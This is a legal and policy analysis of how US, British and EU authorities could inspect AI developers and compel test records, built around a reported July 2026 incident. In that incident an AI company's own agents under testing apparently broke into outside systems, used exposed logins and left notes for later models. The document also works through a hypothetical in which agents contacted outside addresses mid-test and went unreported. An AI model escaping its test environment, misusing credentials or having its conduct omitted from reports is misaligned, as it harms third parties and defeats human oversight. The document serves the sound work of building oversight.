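Section 8(a) doesn't mention warrants. On 11 September 1975, an OSHA inspector arrived at Barlow's, Inc., an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho, and asked to see the working areas. Its president, Bill Barlow, asked whether anyone had complained. Nobody had; the company had come up in the agency's selection process. Barlow then asked for a warrant. The inspector had none, so Barlow refused to let him past the customer area. He refused again the following January, after a federal court ordered him to admit the inspector.

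In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled five to three for Barlow. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the majority held that it protects businesses as well as homes and applies to safety inspections as well as criminal investigations. Without a warrant, an inspector may still look at what any customer could see. The majority's main concern was that Section 8(a) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act gave officials, particularly those in the field, almost complete discretion over whom to search and when.

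The administrative warrant that the majority required is fairly easy to get. The agency doesn't need the evidence of an offence that the police would need. It can instead show that it chose the business under a general plan with neutral criteria, such as the number of workers in each industry and how often the agency intends to visit. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the company, so the inspector can still arrive unannounced. An official training page from NOAA's *Workplace Inspections* accordingly lists two ways for OSHA inspectors to enter, with the employer's consent or with a warrant.

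Justice Stevens, dissenting, pointed out that the Fourth Amendment allows no warrant without probable cause, and that a routine inspection by definition starts without any reason to suspect a violation. He thought the majority had weakened the probable cause requirement so that it could require warrants, and he would have asked only whether the inspections were reasonable. His objection is strong as a reading of the text, but even an easily obtained administrative warrant is useful because the owner learns from it, before the search begins, what the inspector may look at.

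The terms of a warrant matter most for documents. OSHA's regulations had claimed a power to review any records directly related to an inspection, but the US Supreme Court rejected the idea that inspectors could do this without a warrant. It added that a warrant should define the scope of a search with particular care where documents are involved. Records are a small part of what an inspector sees at a plumbing business but nearly all of what one would see at an AI developer, so the wording of the warrant would largely decide what the visit could achieve.

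### Closely regulated industries

Officials can inspect some businesses without a warrant. In November 1982, five plain-clothes police officers entered a Brooklyn junkyard and asked its owner, Joseph Burger, for his licence and his record of vehicles and parts. He had neither. The officers copied identification numbers from the cars, found that some were stolen, and arrested him. A New York law allowed such inspections, and the US Supreme Court upheld it in *New York v. Burger* (1987) on the ground that junkyards are a "closely regulated" industry, whose owners can't expect much privacy.

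Even in such an industry, an inspection without a warrant must meet three further conditions. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, and warrantless inspections must be necessary to make the regulation work. The law must also provide an adequate substitute for a warrant by giving owners notice that regular inspections will occur and limiting their time, place and scope. In Burger's case, New York met the second condition by showing that stolen parts pass through a yard quickly, so officers who had to get a warrant first would often arrive too late.

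AI is a young industry, but in *Burger*, a case about a junkyard, the judges didn't think youth alone should rule out warrantless inspections. They quoted an earlier decision about stone quarries, which had said it would be absurd if new industries such as nuclear power could never face warrantless searches merely because their rules were recent. Advocates of AI inspections would cite that passage. But the judges also relied on the trade's history. Although the law requiring car dismantlers to accept inspections dated only from 1979, New York had regulated junk dealers for at least 140 years, and the judges treated dismantling as a new branch of that old trade. AI development is not so obviously a branch of an older regulated trade.

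The exception for closely regulated industries became harder to use after the US Supreme Court's decision in *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on request, and a hotelier who refused risked six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The justices struck down the requirement by five votes to four because hoteliers had no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before being penalised. The majority said the Court had recognised only four industries as closely regulated in 45 years (liquor, firearms, mining and car junkyards) and refused to add hotels. Justice Scalia, in dissent, thought a quick look at a register was an entirely reasonable way to deter crimes such as human trafficking. Little's *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required* concluded that the ruling appeared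 to narrow the exception, and later litigation also suggests this. According to animallaw.info, an appeals court revived a challenge to warrantless inspections of a licensed trade because the industry lacked a long tradition of regulation and the rules didn't clearly warn its members of surprise visits.

The majority gave two main reasons for leaving hotels out, and the second helps AI developers more than the first. The first was that nothing in running a hotel poses a clear and significant risk to the public, although criminals can misuse one. A developer would say the same of its models, but the July intrusion weakens that comparison because the attack came out of the developer's own testing, not a customer's misuse. The second was that most of the rules for hotels also applied to many other businesses, and the majority feared that if such rules counted as close regulation, the exception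 would swallow the rule. AI developers mostly face general consumer law, and even California's SB 53 gives them no reason to expect inspectors.

### What an American AI inspectorate would need

Inspectors would first need a statute, because no US agency has a general power to enter an AI developer's premises and examine its tests. If Congress created an inspectorate, the easiest design to defend in court would use administrative warrants. The law could, for example, require an annual inspection of every company that trains models above a stated computing threshold, and let the agency draw the order of visits by lot. If a company refused entry, the agency would show a judge the plan and the company's place in it, which would be enough to get a warrant to enter without consent. The company would get no warning if the judge issued the warrant privately.

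Entry without consent or a warrant would require much more. Congress would have to regulate AI development in detail, probably with licences, so that any developer would know to expect inspections. The statute would have to specify who may inspect, which premises and systems they may examine, and roughly how often. The schemes that the US Supreme Court has upheld called for regular visits, at least four a year for underground mines. Congress would also need evidence that the time taken to get a warrant would defeat the inspection. That evidence may be hard to find because, although a company can change a network setting in seconds, its systems often record the change, and an agency could require companies to keep those records where staff can't edit them.

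A state's constitution might require inspectors to get warrants even where the Fourth Amendment does not. New York's highest court rejected the exception for closely regulated industries under the state constitution in *People v. Scott* (1992), so inspectors enforcing a New York law such as the RAISE Act would probably need warrants however detailed the legislature made it. Making consent to inspection a condition of a licence would be legally risky. In the case reported by animallaw.info, the appeals court also revived the claim that the state had unlawfully made business owners give up their Fourth Amendment rights to get a licence.

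If the inspectorate mainly needed records, it could issue an administrative subpoena on arrival. The majority in *Patel* suggested this for hotels, since an officer can fill in a simple form on the spot and the owner can ask for a review before any penalty. An officer who suspected tampering could guard the register in the meantime. Officers cannot physically guard logs in a distant data centre, so a law for AI would need an immediate duty to preserve data, similar to an order under paragraph (e) but written for remote servers.

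Officials can always enter without a warrant in a true emergency. That power would have helped little in July, because OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until a week after the attack ended.

An inspector who visits once a year sees only what a company is doing that day. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US nuclear power plants, has stationed its own inspectors at them since the late 1970s. These resident inspectors have offices on site and are entitled to the same immediate access as regular plant employees. They can attend the morning meeting, notice that a repair has been postponed for a third week and ask the night shift about it. A resident at an AI developer could watch tests as they ran, and might have seen the July agents' first contact with the outside world if they had been looking at the right screen. The arrangement depends on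 a licence, however, which American AI developers don't need.

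## Demanding documents and written answers

American officials have no licensing scheme that would let them station an inspector at OpenAI, so the attorneys general and the FTC have examined the July intrusion by sending the company written orders. Some are subpoenas and others are civil investigative demands, but officials prepare and follow up on both in much the same way. Alabama's order is the best example because the state published all of it, including the instructions and the statement it wanted someone at OpenAI to swear to.

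### Legal basis and authorisation

Section 57b–1 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code lets the FTC send a civil investigative demand whenever it has reason to believe that someone may hold material relevant to an unfair or deceptive practice. The recipient doesn't have to be a suspect. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the FTC's inquiry also includes METR, which OpenAI and Anthropic used to analyse incidents. The agency could demand METR's notes without accusing it of anything.

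An FTC demand must describe the suspected conduct and name the law it may have broken. Only a commissioner can sign it, acting under a resolution of the whole Commission. These resolutions can be very broad. In November 2023 the FTC adopted one that lets its staff use these demands for ten years in investigations of AI products and services, so the agency probably didn't need a new vote before writing to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026.

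State officials need less approval. Section 8-19-9 of the Code of Alabama lets the attorney general issue subpoenas in any inquiry into possible violations of the Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Katherine Robertson, the office's chief counsel, issued the OpenAI subpoena on 20 August on behalf of Attorney General Steve Marshall. In California, section 11180 of the Government Code lets the head of a state department investigate matters within the department's responsibility, and the head can delegate the work.

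### Written answers and testimony

The three laws let officials require different things. The FTC can demand documents, physical objects, written answers, oral testimony or any combination. California's attorney general has similar powers under section 11181 of the California Government Code, which covers witnesses, documents, objects and written questions.

When the FTC takes testimony, an investigator puts the witness under oath in a closed room, with only a stenographer and the witness's lawyer present. The lawyer can advise the witness privately about any question but may object only on the basis of a legal right or privilege. A witness who refuses to answer for fear of self-incrimination may still have to testify, but prosecutors then generally can't use the answers against them. Testimony under this law goes to the agency's own investigators, although CBS News reported that the FTC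 could make the AI companies testify before Congress.

Alabama's statute is much less detailed. The attorney general may order people to "appear and produce relevant papers, documents, and physical evidence" and may put them under oath. The statute doesn't mention written questions or expressly provide for testimony. Alabama nevertheless told OpenAI to respond in writing, and in four of its sixteen requests it asked the company to identify people or systems or to describe its safety measures. OpenAI could object that an order to produce papers doesn't oblige it to write new ones. The state could reply that there is little point in putting people under oath unless they have to answer questions, which is a good argument for requiring testimony but a weaker one for requiring written answers.

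If OpenAI won that argument, it could also avoid part of the document search. Request 6 covers documents about the safety measures that OpenAI describes in its answer to Request 5, and Request 9 covers concerns raised by the people it names in its answer to Request 8. If OpenAI declined to answer Requests 5 and 8, it could say that no documents fell within Requests 6 and 9. Alabama could have avoided this problem by asking for the documents without tying them to the written answers.

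Other states have clearer powers. Under section 44-1524 of the Arizona Revised Statutes, the attorney general may require a written statement under oath and question anyone under oath about the sale or advertisement of merchandise. But the attorney general first needs reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken the law or is about to. An engineer who worked only on an unreleased model could also say that she knows nothing about sales.

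### Definitions

Much of a demand's effect depends on its definitions, and Alabama's lawyers wrote fourteen. They defined "You" to include six OpenAI entities and their employees, agents, board members and affiliates, so the company can't refuse to produce a file because another part of the group holds it. They based the definition of the July intrusion on OpenAI's blog post as it stood on 6 August and Hugging Face's technical timeline as it stood on 19 August, so later edits to either page don't change what OpenAI has to produce. The definition also covers any other incident in July in which an OpenAI model got into a system without permission.

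"Document" has the widest definition. It starts from Federal Rule of Evidence 1001, which covers words and numbers set down in any form, and adds any other record, regardless of who made it or how it is stored. Emails, chat messages, test transcripts and network logs all count. Each version that differs in any way is a separate document. If three managers wrote comments on a draft safety report, OpenAI would have to produce all three copies as well as the final report, and the state could see which warnings somebody removed. The drawback is the volume of material, because a system that saves a settings file every few minutes may hold thousands of nearly identical copies.

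The FTC's latest definition of "documents" is more explicit about AI than Alabama's. On 28 October the agency sent orders to nine companies under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it require reports for a study of an industry. According to the National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* (2026), these orders define documents to include messages on employees' own devices and material in generative AI tools such as ChatGPT and Claude. Alabama's definition is probably wide enough to cover an engineer asking ChatGPT to explain a strange log entry, but naming the tools would still help because OpenAI's staff would then know to search them.

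Whether the subpoena covers files stored elsewhere depends on the phrase "possession, custody, or control". US courts generally treat a document as within a company's control if the company has a legal right to obtain it, so OpenAI would have to produce logs from servers it rents, including servers abroad. The subpoena doesn't cover Hugging Face's own logs, which the state would have to request from Hugging Face.

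### Alabama's sixteen requests

The requests fall into five groups:

| What Alabama asked for | Requests | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The people, systems and events involved in the July intrusion, and the damage | 1–4, 10 | Request 2 covers every log and message about the test |
| Safety measures and testing policies | 5, 6, 14 | Request 14 covers evaluations of every OpenAI model |
| The unreleased model, and tests of hacking ability | 7, 16 | Request 7 covers anything about the model |
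| Staff who raised concerns about testing | 8, 9 | No limit to July or to hacking tests |
| Other incidents, including logins that models found and notes that models left for later versions | 11–13, 15 | Requests 11, 12 and 15 overlap |

US courts usually enforce a demand if the investigation is within the official's authority, the wording isn't too vague and the material is reasonably relevant. Several of Alabama's requests should pass easily. Request 3 asks OpenAI to identify every network, account and device involved in the intrusion, a list its engineers would have needed for their own investigation. Request 5 asks it to describe the safety measures in one set of tests. Request 10 asks only for documents "sufficient to ascertain" the harm done, a limit no other request has, so OpenAI can stop searching once it has produced enough to show the losses. Request 15 uses OpenAI's own words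 about models finding and using exposed logins, so the company would struggle to argue that the request is too vague.

Request 2 asks for all documents about the intrusion and the testing that led to it. It's too large to answer quickly, but it's central to the investigation, so a court would probably narrow it rather than reject it.

Requests 7 and 14 are too broad to enforce as written. Request 7 covers all materials relating to the unreleased model, which could include its weights and, read literally, also includes training data, chip invoices and advertising plans. Most of that would not help Alabama determine whether OpenAI had deceived or harmed consumers. The state could have asked for the model's safety evaluations, the tools and permissions it had in July, and the messages in which staff decided to test it without the usual filters. Request 14 covers any policy or practice meant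 to ensure the safety of any evaluation of OpenAI's models. It would be much easier to enforce if limited to tests of hacking ability over the previous two years.

Request 11 has a less obvious problem. It covers other "incidents" in which an OpenAI agent identified or used credentials or account information on publicly available services. An agent that logs in to a customer's airline account to change a flight has the customer's permission, and only the word "incidents" excludes millions of such sessions from the request. Request 12 is better drafted because it is limited to unauthorised access.

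The subpoena also has no general start date. OpenAI began in 2015, so a complaint about a test in its first year would fall within Request 8. The FTC's October pricing orders, by contrast, limit almost all requests to material from January 2023 onwards. Alabama's definition of "relating to" widens the requests further by covering anything relevant "in any way" and anything that gives the background.

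Investigators have some reason to write broad demands. They don't know how a company labels its files, and a company can use a narrow phrase to avoid producing an awkward document. They also expect to negotiate. But a demand that covers almost everything gives the company a good reason to ask for more time and leaves its staff unsure what to look for first. Alabama would have been in a stronger position if it had marked four or five requests as urgent and set a start date for the rest.

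### Service, preservation and negotiation

Alabama sent the subpoena by certified mail to OpenAI's general counsel in San Francisco on 20 August, four days before announcing it. The FTC can also use registered or certified mail, or deliver a demand by hand to the company's main office or an executive. It may serve people abroad under the rules that federal courts use for foreign service. Section 11184 of the California Government Code requires the state to serve its subpoenas the same way as the summons that starts a lawsuit.

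OpenAI had until 10 a.m. on 14 September to respond, 25 days after Alabama posted the subpoena. The companies in the FTC's pricing study have 45 days. OpenAI told CNN on 24 August that it would give the authorities a technical report, according to Scripps News, so Alabama's deadline was reasonable for the files the company was already collecting for its own review. It was also reasonable for lists of staff and systems. The deadline was far too short for a search of every safety complaint in the company's history.

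Once the subpoena arrives, OpenAI must not destroy anything that may be relevant, and it must tell the attorney general's office at once if something is lost. If a document no longer exists, the company has to say who destroyed it, when and why. In practice, its engineers have to switch off all automatic deletion.

A subpoena can't stop the testing. In their letter of 3 August, the fifteen attorneys general had also demanded that OpenAI halt the kind of tests that led to the hack until it could show that it could run them safely, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office. If OpenAI refused, the states would need a court order to stop the tests. A British inspector who thinks an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury can serve a prohibition notice to stop it immediately.

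Negotiation usually starts soon after service. The FTC's rules require the recipient to meet the agency's staff within 14 days of receiving a demand, or before the deadline for a petition to quash if that comes first. The two sides discuss whose files the company will search, which dates to cover and which search terms to use. Senior FTC staff can change the terms of the demand. Alabama's subpoena doesn't require a meeting, but it lets the attorney general's office agree to a different format and names a lawyer to contact about electronic files.

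In a sensible agreement, OpenAI might first hand over its existing incident reports, the test settings and the names of everyone involved. It could then search the messages of twenty or thirty of those people from May to August, and then produce the logs of selected agents. The state should insist on getting the names first. OpenAI knows who was on duty when an alarm went off and the state doesn't, so if the company chooses whose messages to search, it could leave out the engineer who saw the alarm, deliberately or not.

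### Production, privilege and the sworn statement

Alabama set one deadline for everything, but its instructions allow delivery in stages. OpenAI must label each hard drive with the number of its "production wave" and number the pages consecutively across waves. Each page has a unique number, known as a Bates number, so that lawyers can refer to it exactly.

The technical instructions run to several pages. OpenAI must supply most documents as images of letter-size pages, with separate text files that investigators can search. It must also supply metadata about each file, such as its author, all its recipients, including hidden ones, and when someone last changed it. These dates could show that an employee rewrote a testing policy the week after the intrusion. The metadata also includes a digital fingerprint of each file, which would change if anyone altered the contents.

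This format suits email much better than machine records, because an investigator can't sort a picture of a log by time or pick out the actions of one agent among 1,200. But Alabama requires companies to produce spreadsheets and databases in their original form. If a database runs on a company's own software, the company must also provide the keys and instructions needed to use it. A careful investigator would ask OpenAI to treat its agent transcripts as a database under that rule.

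If OpenAI withholds a document as legally privileged, it must list the document's number, type, date, subject, author and recipients in a privilege log and explain which privilege applies. Where only part of a document is privileged, OpenAI must black out that part and produce the rest. Even though the contents stay secret, a log entry for a memo about "test network isolation" from a lawyer to three managers in June would show the state that the managers had discussed the subject before the intrusion, and whom to question. The subpoena's appendix says OpenAI may not mask any portion of a document, but the numbering rules and main instructions allow redactions for privilege. Those more specific provisions would almost certainly prevail.

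Finally, the person who supervised the response must swear in an affidavit that they made a "diligent, complete, and comprehensive search" and that OpenAI has withheld nothing except privileged material. They must also attach a list of everyone who helped prepare the response and everyone who could testify that it is complete and the documents are genuine. That list gives the state witnesses if it later suspects that something is missing. The FTC's statute itself requires a sworn certificate of completeness from someone who knows the facts, while Alabama's mentions only the power to put people under oath.

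The affidavit gives OpenAI a strong reason to settle the scope first. Someone could honestly swear to a complete search of thirty people's messages over four months, but not of every document about every evaluation, because the company's staff sometimes struggle to keep up with their test data.

If a company refuses to comply with a demand, the FTC applies to a federal district court, and California applies to a state superior court under section 11187 of the California Government Code. Alabama can apply to any "court of competent jurisdiction". A company that disobeys the court's order is in contempt. *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), a California Supreme Court case, arose after a trial judge fined Rocklite $500 for withholding documents and ordered its officers jailed until it produced them.

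### What the other demands sought and produced

The number of states behind the multistate subpoena of June 2026, which concerned ChatGPT's users and not the intrusion, is uncertain. The figure of 42 comes from press reports. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press article, mentions only "several states", and a dozen attorneys general whom the agency emailed had not replied. States often work together because a company then has to deal with one set of requests, and a small office can use documents it couldn't have obtained alone.

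On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT. Each filed in its own state court, according to the Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of misleading people about the chatbot's safety and endangering children, but they also cite the cybersecurity incidents as evidence of poor risk management, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). The June subpoena covered a similar subject, but it isn't clear whether the eight states took part in it or used any documents obtained through it.

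California described its subpoena of OpenAI on 29 or 30 September only in general terms. Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office was asking "additional questions regarding cybersecurity incidents and risks", according to the California Department of Justice. The word "additional" suggests the state had already asked some questions, and it had announced a formal investigation in August. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

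California sued OpenAI about seven weeks after serving the subpoena. By the state's account, OpenAI had provided very little of use by then. A first delivery often consists of documents that are easy to find and harmless to release, so OpenAI could still truthfully say it was cooperating. California could have asked a court to enforce the subpoena, but it chose to sue and seek the files through discovery. OpenAI can now ask the judge to dismiss the case before the state gets them.

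The FTC's 14 October demands to OpenAI and Anthropic each run to more than 50 pages, according to an unnamed source cited by Curi. They cover incidents, marketing, safeguards and privacy policies. On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson confirmed this to Axios and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but didn't say whether they included OpenAI executives, Infobae reported. By early November the FTC had taken neither company to court. In its application to go public, Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that the inquiry could be costly and could force it to change its models.

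The FTC's first investigation of OpenAI shows that a demand may lead to little the public can see. The demand, which The Washington Post published in July 2023, contained roughly fifty written questions and over a dozen requests for documents. It asked, among other things, how OpenAI assessed risks before releasing a model, what it did about false statements about real people, and how a software bug had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details that March. More than three years later, the FTC has announced neither a lawsuit nor a settlement. It seldom announces that it has closed an investigation, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's answers satisfied the agency or the staff turned to other work.

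In January 2024 the FTC used a different power to send compulsory orders to OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft about their investments and partnerships (ABC News, *FTC launches inquiry into artificial intelligence deals such as Microsoft's OpenAI partnership*). The orders led to a public staff report a year later. An industry study usually ends with a report, whereas an investigation of one company can end without public findings.

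Alabama doesn't appear to have sued OpenAI or asked a court to enforce its subpoena, and neither side has announced what OpenAI produced by 14 September.

### Section 27 of the British Act

Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, can also demand information in writing. Section 27 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 lets it serve a notice on any person, specifying the information they must supply, the deadline and the form of the answer. Ignoring the notice is an offence, as is knowingly or recklessly giving a false answer.

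To issue the notice, the HSE needs the consent of the Secretary of State, the responsible government minister, who may give a general consent for a whole class of cases. It must also need the information for its own functions or for those of another enforcing authority, such as a local council. Inspectors and councils cannot issue the notice themselves, so a council inspector examining a developer's London office would have to persuade the HSE to do so. Because the HSE's functions include research and advice as well as enforcement, it can ask questions without suspecting an offence or planning a visit.

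The HSE could, for example, ask a British developer how many times in the past year an agent under test had reached the internet, how long staff took to notice, and whether the company had considered that someone could be hurt. The HSE would have to connect its questions to health or safety, and the presumption against applying British laws abroad would make it hard to question a parent company in California.

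Section 27 covers almost exactly what Alabama's statute leaves out. It clearly allows written questions, but it refers to "information" rather than documents, so a company could dispute whether it must hand over original files. The HSE could avoid much of that dispute by specifying that answers include copies of the relevant data, or an inspector could require the documents under the separate power in section 20. Section 27 doesn't provide for a sworn certificate or oral testimony, so an official who doubted a written answer would have to send an inspector to question the staff.

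## Obtaining evaluation records

When a company describes a test in a written answer or published safety report, it is summarising files it holds. An official who doubts the summary needs those files and has to know which of them would show an error in it.

### What a complete record contains

A test report gives an outsider the company's conclusions. With the transcripts and the scoring program, an outsider can rescore the answers and check the original score. Repeating the test also requires the model and a copy of the test environment, and the results will differ somewhat because a model doesn't respond identically each time. Rescoring is cheaper and safer, since nobody has to run a model that can hack.

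To check an evaluation properly, an outsider needs some files that companies rarely publish. One is a list of every attempt that staff started, including those they stopped, repeated or left out. Without this list, the outsider could not tell whether a company ran a test five times and reported only the most reassuring result. The outsider also needs each attempt's mark and either the scoring program or the instructions given to the person or model that did the marking. The settings for each attempt are needed too, because a model with two hours and a web browser may do far better than the same model with ten minutes and no tools.

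The record must also identify the exact version of the model. In April 2025 Meta publicised the high ranking of its Llama 4 Maverick model on a public leaderboard, but an experimental version tuned for conversation had earned that ranking, and Meta released a different version.

Agent transcripts should include the reasoning the model wrote between its actions. If a company keeps only the commands, an investigator can see that an agent contacted an outside server but lacks the best evidence of why.

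### Tracing a score back to the transcripts

Suppose a developer reports that its new model succeeded in 18% of its attempts at a set of hacking tasks. The company's published safety framework promises extra safeguards at 20%. There were 50 tasks and ten attempts at each, so the figure represents 90 successes out of 500. An investigator who wants to check it should ask for these files:

| File | What it would show |
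|---|---|
| The spreadsheet behind the figure, and all drafts of the report | Whether staff first calculated a different score |
| The list of every attempt started, with reasons for leaving any out | Whether there were really only 500 |
| The settings for each attempt | Whether the model, tools and time limits were the same throughout |
| The scoring program and its earlier versions | Whether staff changed the rules after seeing results |
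| The transcripts | Whether the failures really were failures |
| The network logs and alarms | Whether any agent got out of the test environment |

The investigator starts with the list, which shows that staff ran 540 attempts and excluded 40 as technical faults. The transcripts show that 28 of these were ordinary crashes. In the other 12, a monitor stopped the agent after it contacted an address outside the test. The report doesn't mention these 12 attempts, which barely affect the score but are probably the most important thing that happened in the test.

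Next, the investigator reads the 90 successes to check whether any agents found the answers without doing the hacking, and finds none that did. The 410 failures are too many to read, so the investigator reads 50 chosen at random. In five, the agent had completed the task, but the scoring program rejected its answer because of a stray space. If a tenth of all the failures are like this, there were about 41 more successes, and the true score is about 26%.

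Because the sample has only 50 items, the share of wrongly marked failures could be anywhere from about 3% to 22% at the usual 95% confidence level, which puts the true score between roughly 21% and 36%. Even the low end is above the level at which the company promised to act, so a stray space could expose it to a lawsuit under California's SB 53.

Random sampling also makes the volume of data easier to manage, because the investigator would need to read about the same number of transcripts even if there were 50,000 attempts. A single agent's transcript can still be hundreds of pages long, and a specialist may have to interpret it. The investigator has to choose the sample from the full list, because a company asked for "representative examples" would choose them itself.

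### Documents under section 20(2)(k)

In Britain, the power to demand such files comes from section 20(2)(k) of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. It lets an inspector require, inspect and copy documents that safety law obliges a company to keep, and any others that the inspector needs to see for an examination or investigation. The company can dispute the inspector's need only for documents of the second kind.

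No British safety law requires a company to keep the results of AI tests. But the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999 require an employer with five or more staff to record the significant findings of its risk assessments, which must cover people outside the company whom its work might endanger. An inspector could ask a London developer for its risk assessment of hacking tests without further justification. If the assessment didn't consider that an agent might escape, the inspector would want to know why, though the company could answer that it saw no risk to anyone's health.

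The transcripts, logs and scores would fall into the second group. The HSE's guidance for inspectors, *Obtaining evidence using section 20 powers*, interprets that group broadly to include any document that helps an inspector decide whether to prosecute. Transcripts of a test from which an agent escaped would easily qualify, but the results of an unrelated test of the model's legal knowledge would not.

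Inspectors may copy documents but not seize the originals, although the HSE allows them to borrow an original if there is no copier on site. This is hardly a limitation with digital records, provided that the copy preserves the dates and other details attached to each file. In simple cases, the HSE's guidance tells inspectors to ask the company to print the information, which would be useless for 500 transcripts. In harder cases an inspector can bring a computer expert to extract the data, and in exceptional ones can have the expert copy an entire hard drive. The HSE relies on paragraph (m) for the power to copy a whole drive, but a court might read that paragraph more narrowly. The guidance also tells inspectors to check that copying the drive is justified and proportionate. An engineer's hard drive may contain little if the records are on a rented server.

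The HSE also warns its inspectors that the Act gives them no power of search. An inspector needs written consent to look through a company's folders, and otherwise has to name the documents, as an American investigator does. But the inspector can first ask someone in the room what the documents are called. Under paragraph (j) an engineer has to say where the list of attempts is, and under paragraph (k) the company has to produce it. The inspector can read it and ask the engineer about the 40 exclusions the same afternoon.

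### What a civil investigative demand can miss

A civil investigative demand covers any log that the company controls, wherever it is stored, but the investigator has to describe the log without having seen the company's files. The law governing the FTC's demands requires the agency to describe documents definitely enough for the company to identify them. A request for "evaluation results" would probably produce only the final reports, while a request for "all documents relating to evaluations" would cover everything but lead to the kind of dispute that Alabama risked with its broadest requests. The most useful file in the hacking example might be called a "sweep manifest" and sit in a folder with an unrelated name, so a lawyer who had never run a test would be unlikely to ask for it.

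Investigators can learn in stages which records to ask for. They can first send a written question requiring the company to list every test of hacking ability since a certain date, the files each test produced, where those files are kept and when the company deletes them. They can then demand the complete record of one test before asking for the rest. An engineer who maintains the testing software could explain the files under oath.

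Working in stages takes weeks, but some systems delete logs after days. In the United States, a company generally has to preserve evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit or investigation. OpenAI had little reason to think its July logs were evidence until it suspected its own agents.

### Why a duty to create records matters more

Inspectors and attorneys general cannot obtain a transcript that nobody saved. A strong power to collect documents is therefore of little use against a company that keeps poor records, and it may even give the company a reason to keep fewer. A duty to create records helps solve this problem. Air accident investigators learn a great deal from flight recorders because aviation authorities required airlines to install them before the crashes happened.

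The agent incidents of 2026 illustrate the problem that a company can't report an escape it failed to record. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, said AI companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, and that the Commission had learnt of some incidents from the press.

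In the United States, duties to keep records also face fewer constitutional problems than surprise inspections. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Patel* left in place hotels' duty to keep guest registers.

There are good objections to relying on duties to write reports and policies. Staff who know that a regulator will read a report may write it more cautiously, and a company can satisfy a badly written rule with policies that don't record what happened in any test. A duty to keep raw records as the testing software produces them is harder to evade, because staff don't write them. Storing these records can be expensive, but the company could keep all of them for a few months and then only a random sample. Somebody also needs the power to inspect the records, or the company has little reason to keep them honestly.

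### What AI laws require companies to record

The main laws that already apply, or soon will, mostly require reports about tests:

| Law | In force | What the company must write or report | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | A safety framework, a report with each new model, summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports | The public sees the framework and model reports. The state's emergency office gets the rest |
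| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | A safety framework and incident reports | The public sees the framework. State officials get the incident reports |
| Article 53 of the EU AI Act | 2 August 2025 | Technical documents covering the model's training, tests and results | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Article 55 of the EU AI Act | 2 August 2025 | Records of adversarial tests, and reports of serious incidents | The AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |

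SB 53 has few rules on raw records. A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a model, and disclose how far it used outside evaluators, but it doesn't have to use any. If it redacts a published document to protect trade secrets or security, it must keep the full text for five years. The Act doesn't expressly require it to keep the transcripts behind the summary. For a model still in testing, like the unreleased one in July, the state would normally receive only a summary of the risks of internal use, every three months or on another schedule the company proposes. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

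The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep records of their tests and results, detailed enough for a third party to repeat the testing, for as long as they offered the model and for five years afterwards. An investigator could have used those records to do everything in the hacking example. The amended Act follows California's law more closely and emphasizes frameworks and reports instead.

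Illinois' SB 315 calls for independent audits of large developers. Their value will depend on whether auditors read the transcripts or only confirm that the company has a testing procedure. California's AB 1405, as Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it in 2025, would create a state register of AI auditors and rules to keep them independent, but would not itself require anyone to have an audit. California's SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would in its original 2025 form let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary and would give developers a defence in lawsuits over harm the model caused. The private bodies would have to keep their documents for ten years, which would give investigators a second source of records. None of these three measures was in force when the July intrusion happened.

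The AI Act's requirements are the most useful to an investigator. Providers of any general-purpose model must document how they tested it and what they found, and providers of the most capable models must also describe their evaluation methods in detail. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). These rules allow a company to describe its tests without handing over records of what the model did.

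The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance, partly fills that gap. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give the AI Office at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks. They also agree to keep their safety documents for at least ten years after releasing the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). Five samples are too few to check a score, so the right to ask for more is much more useful than the minimum. In the hacking example, where about 41 of the 500 attempts had the wrong mark, five random samples would include any of them only about a third of the time.

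### The Commission's requests under Article 91

Article 91 of the AI Act gives the Commission a power similar to section 20(2)(k). The Commission can ask a provider for the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for anything else it needs to assess whether the provider is complying. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the Commission must give the legal basis and purpose of each request, specify the information it wants, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer. These fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

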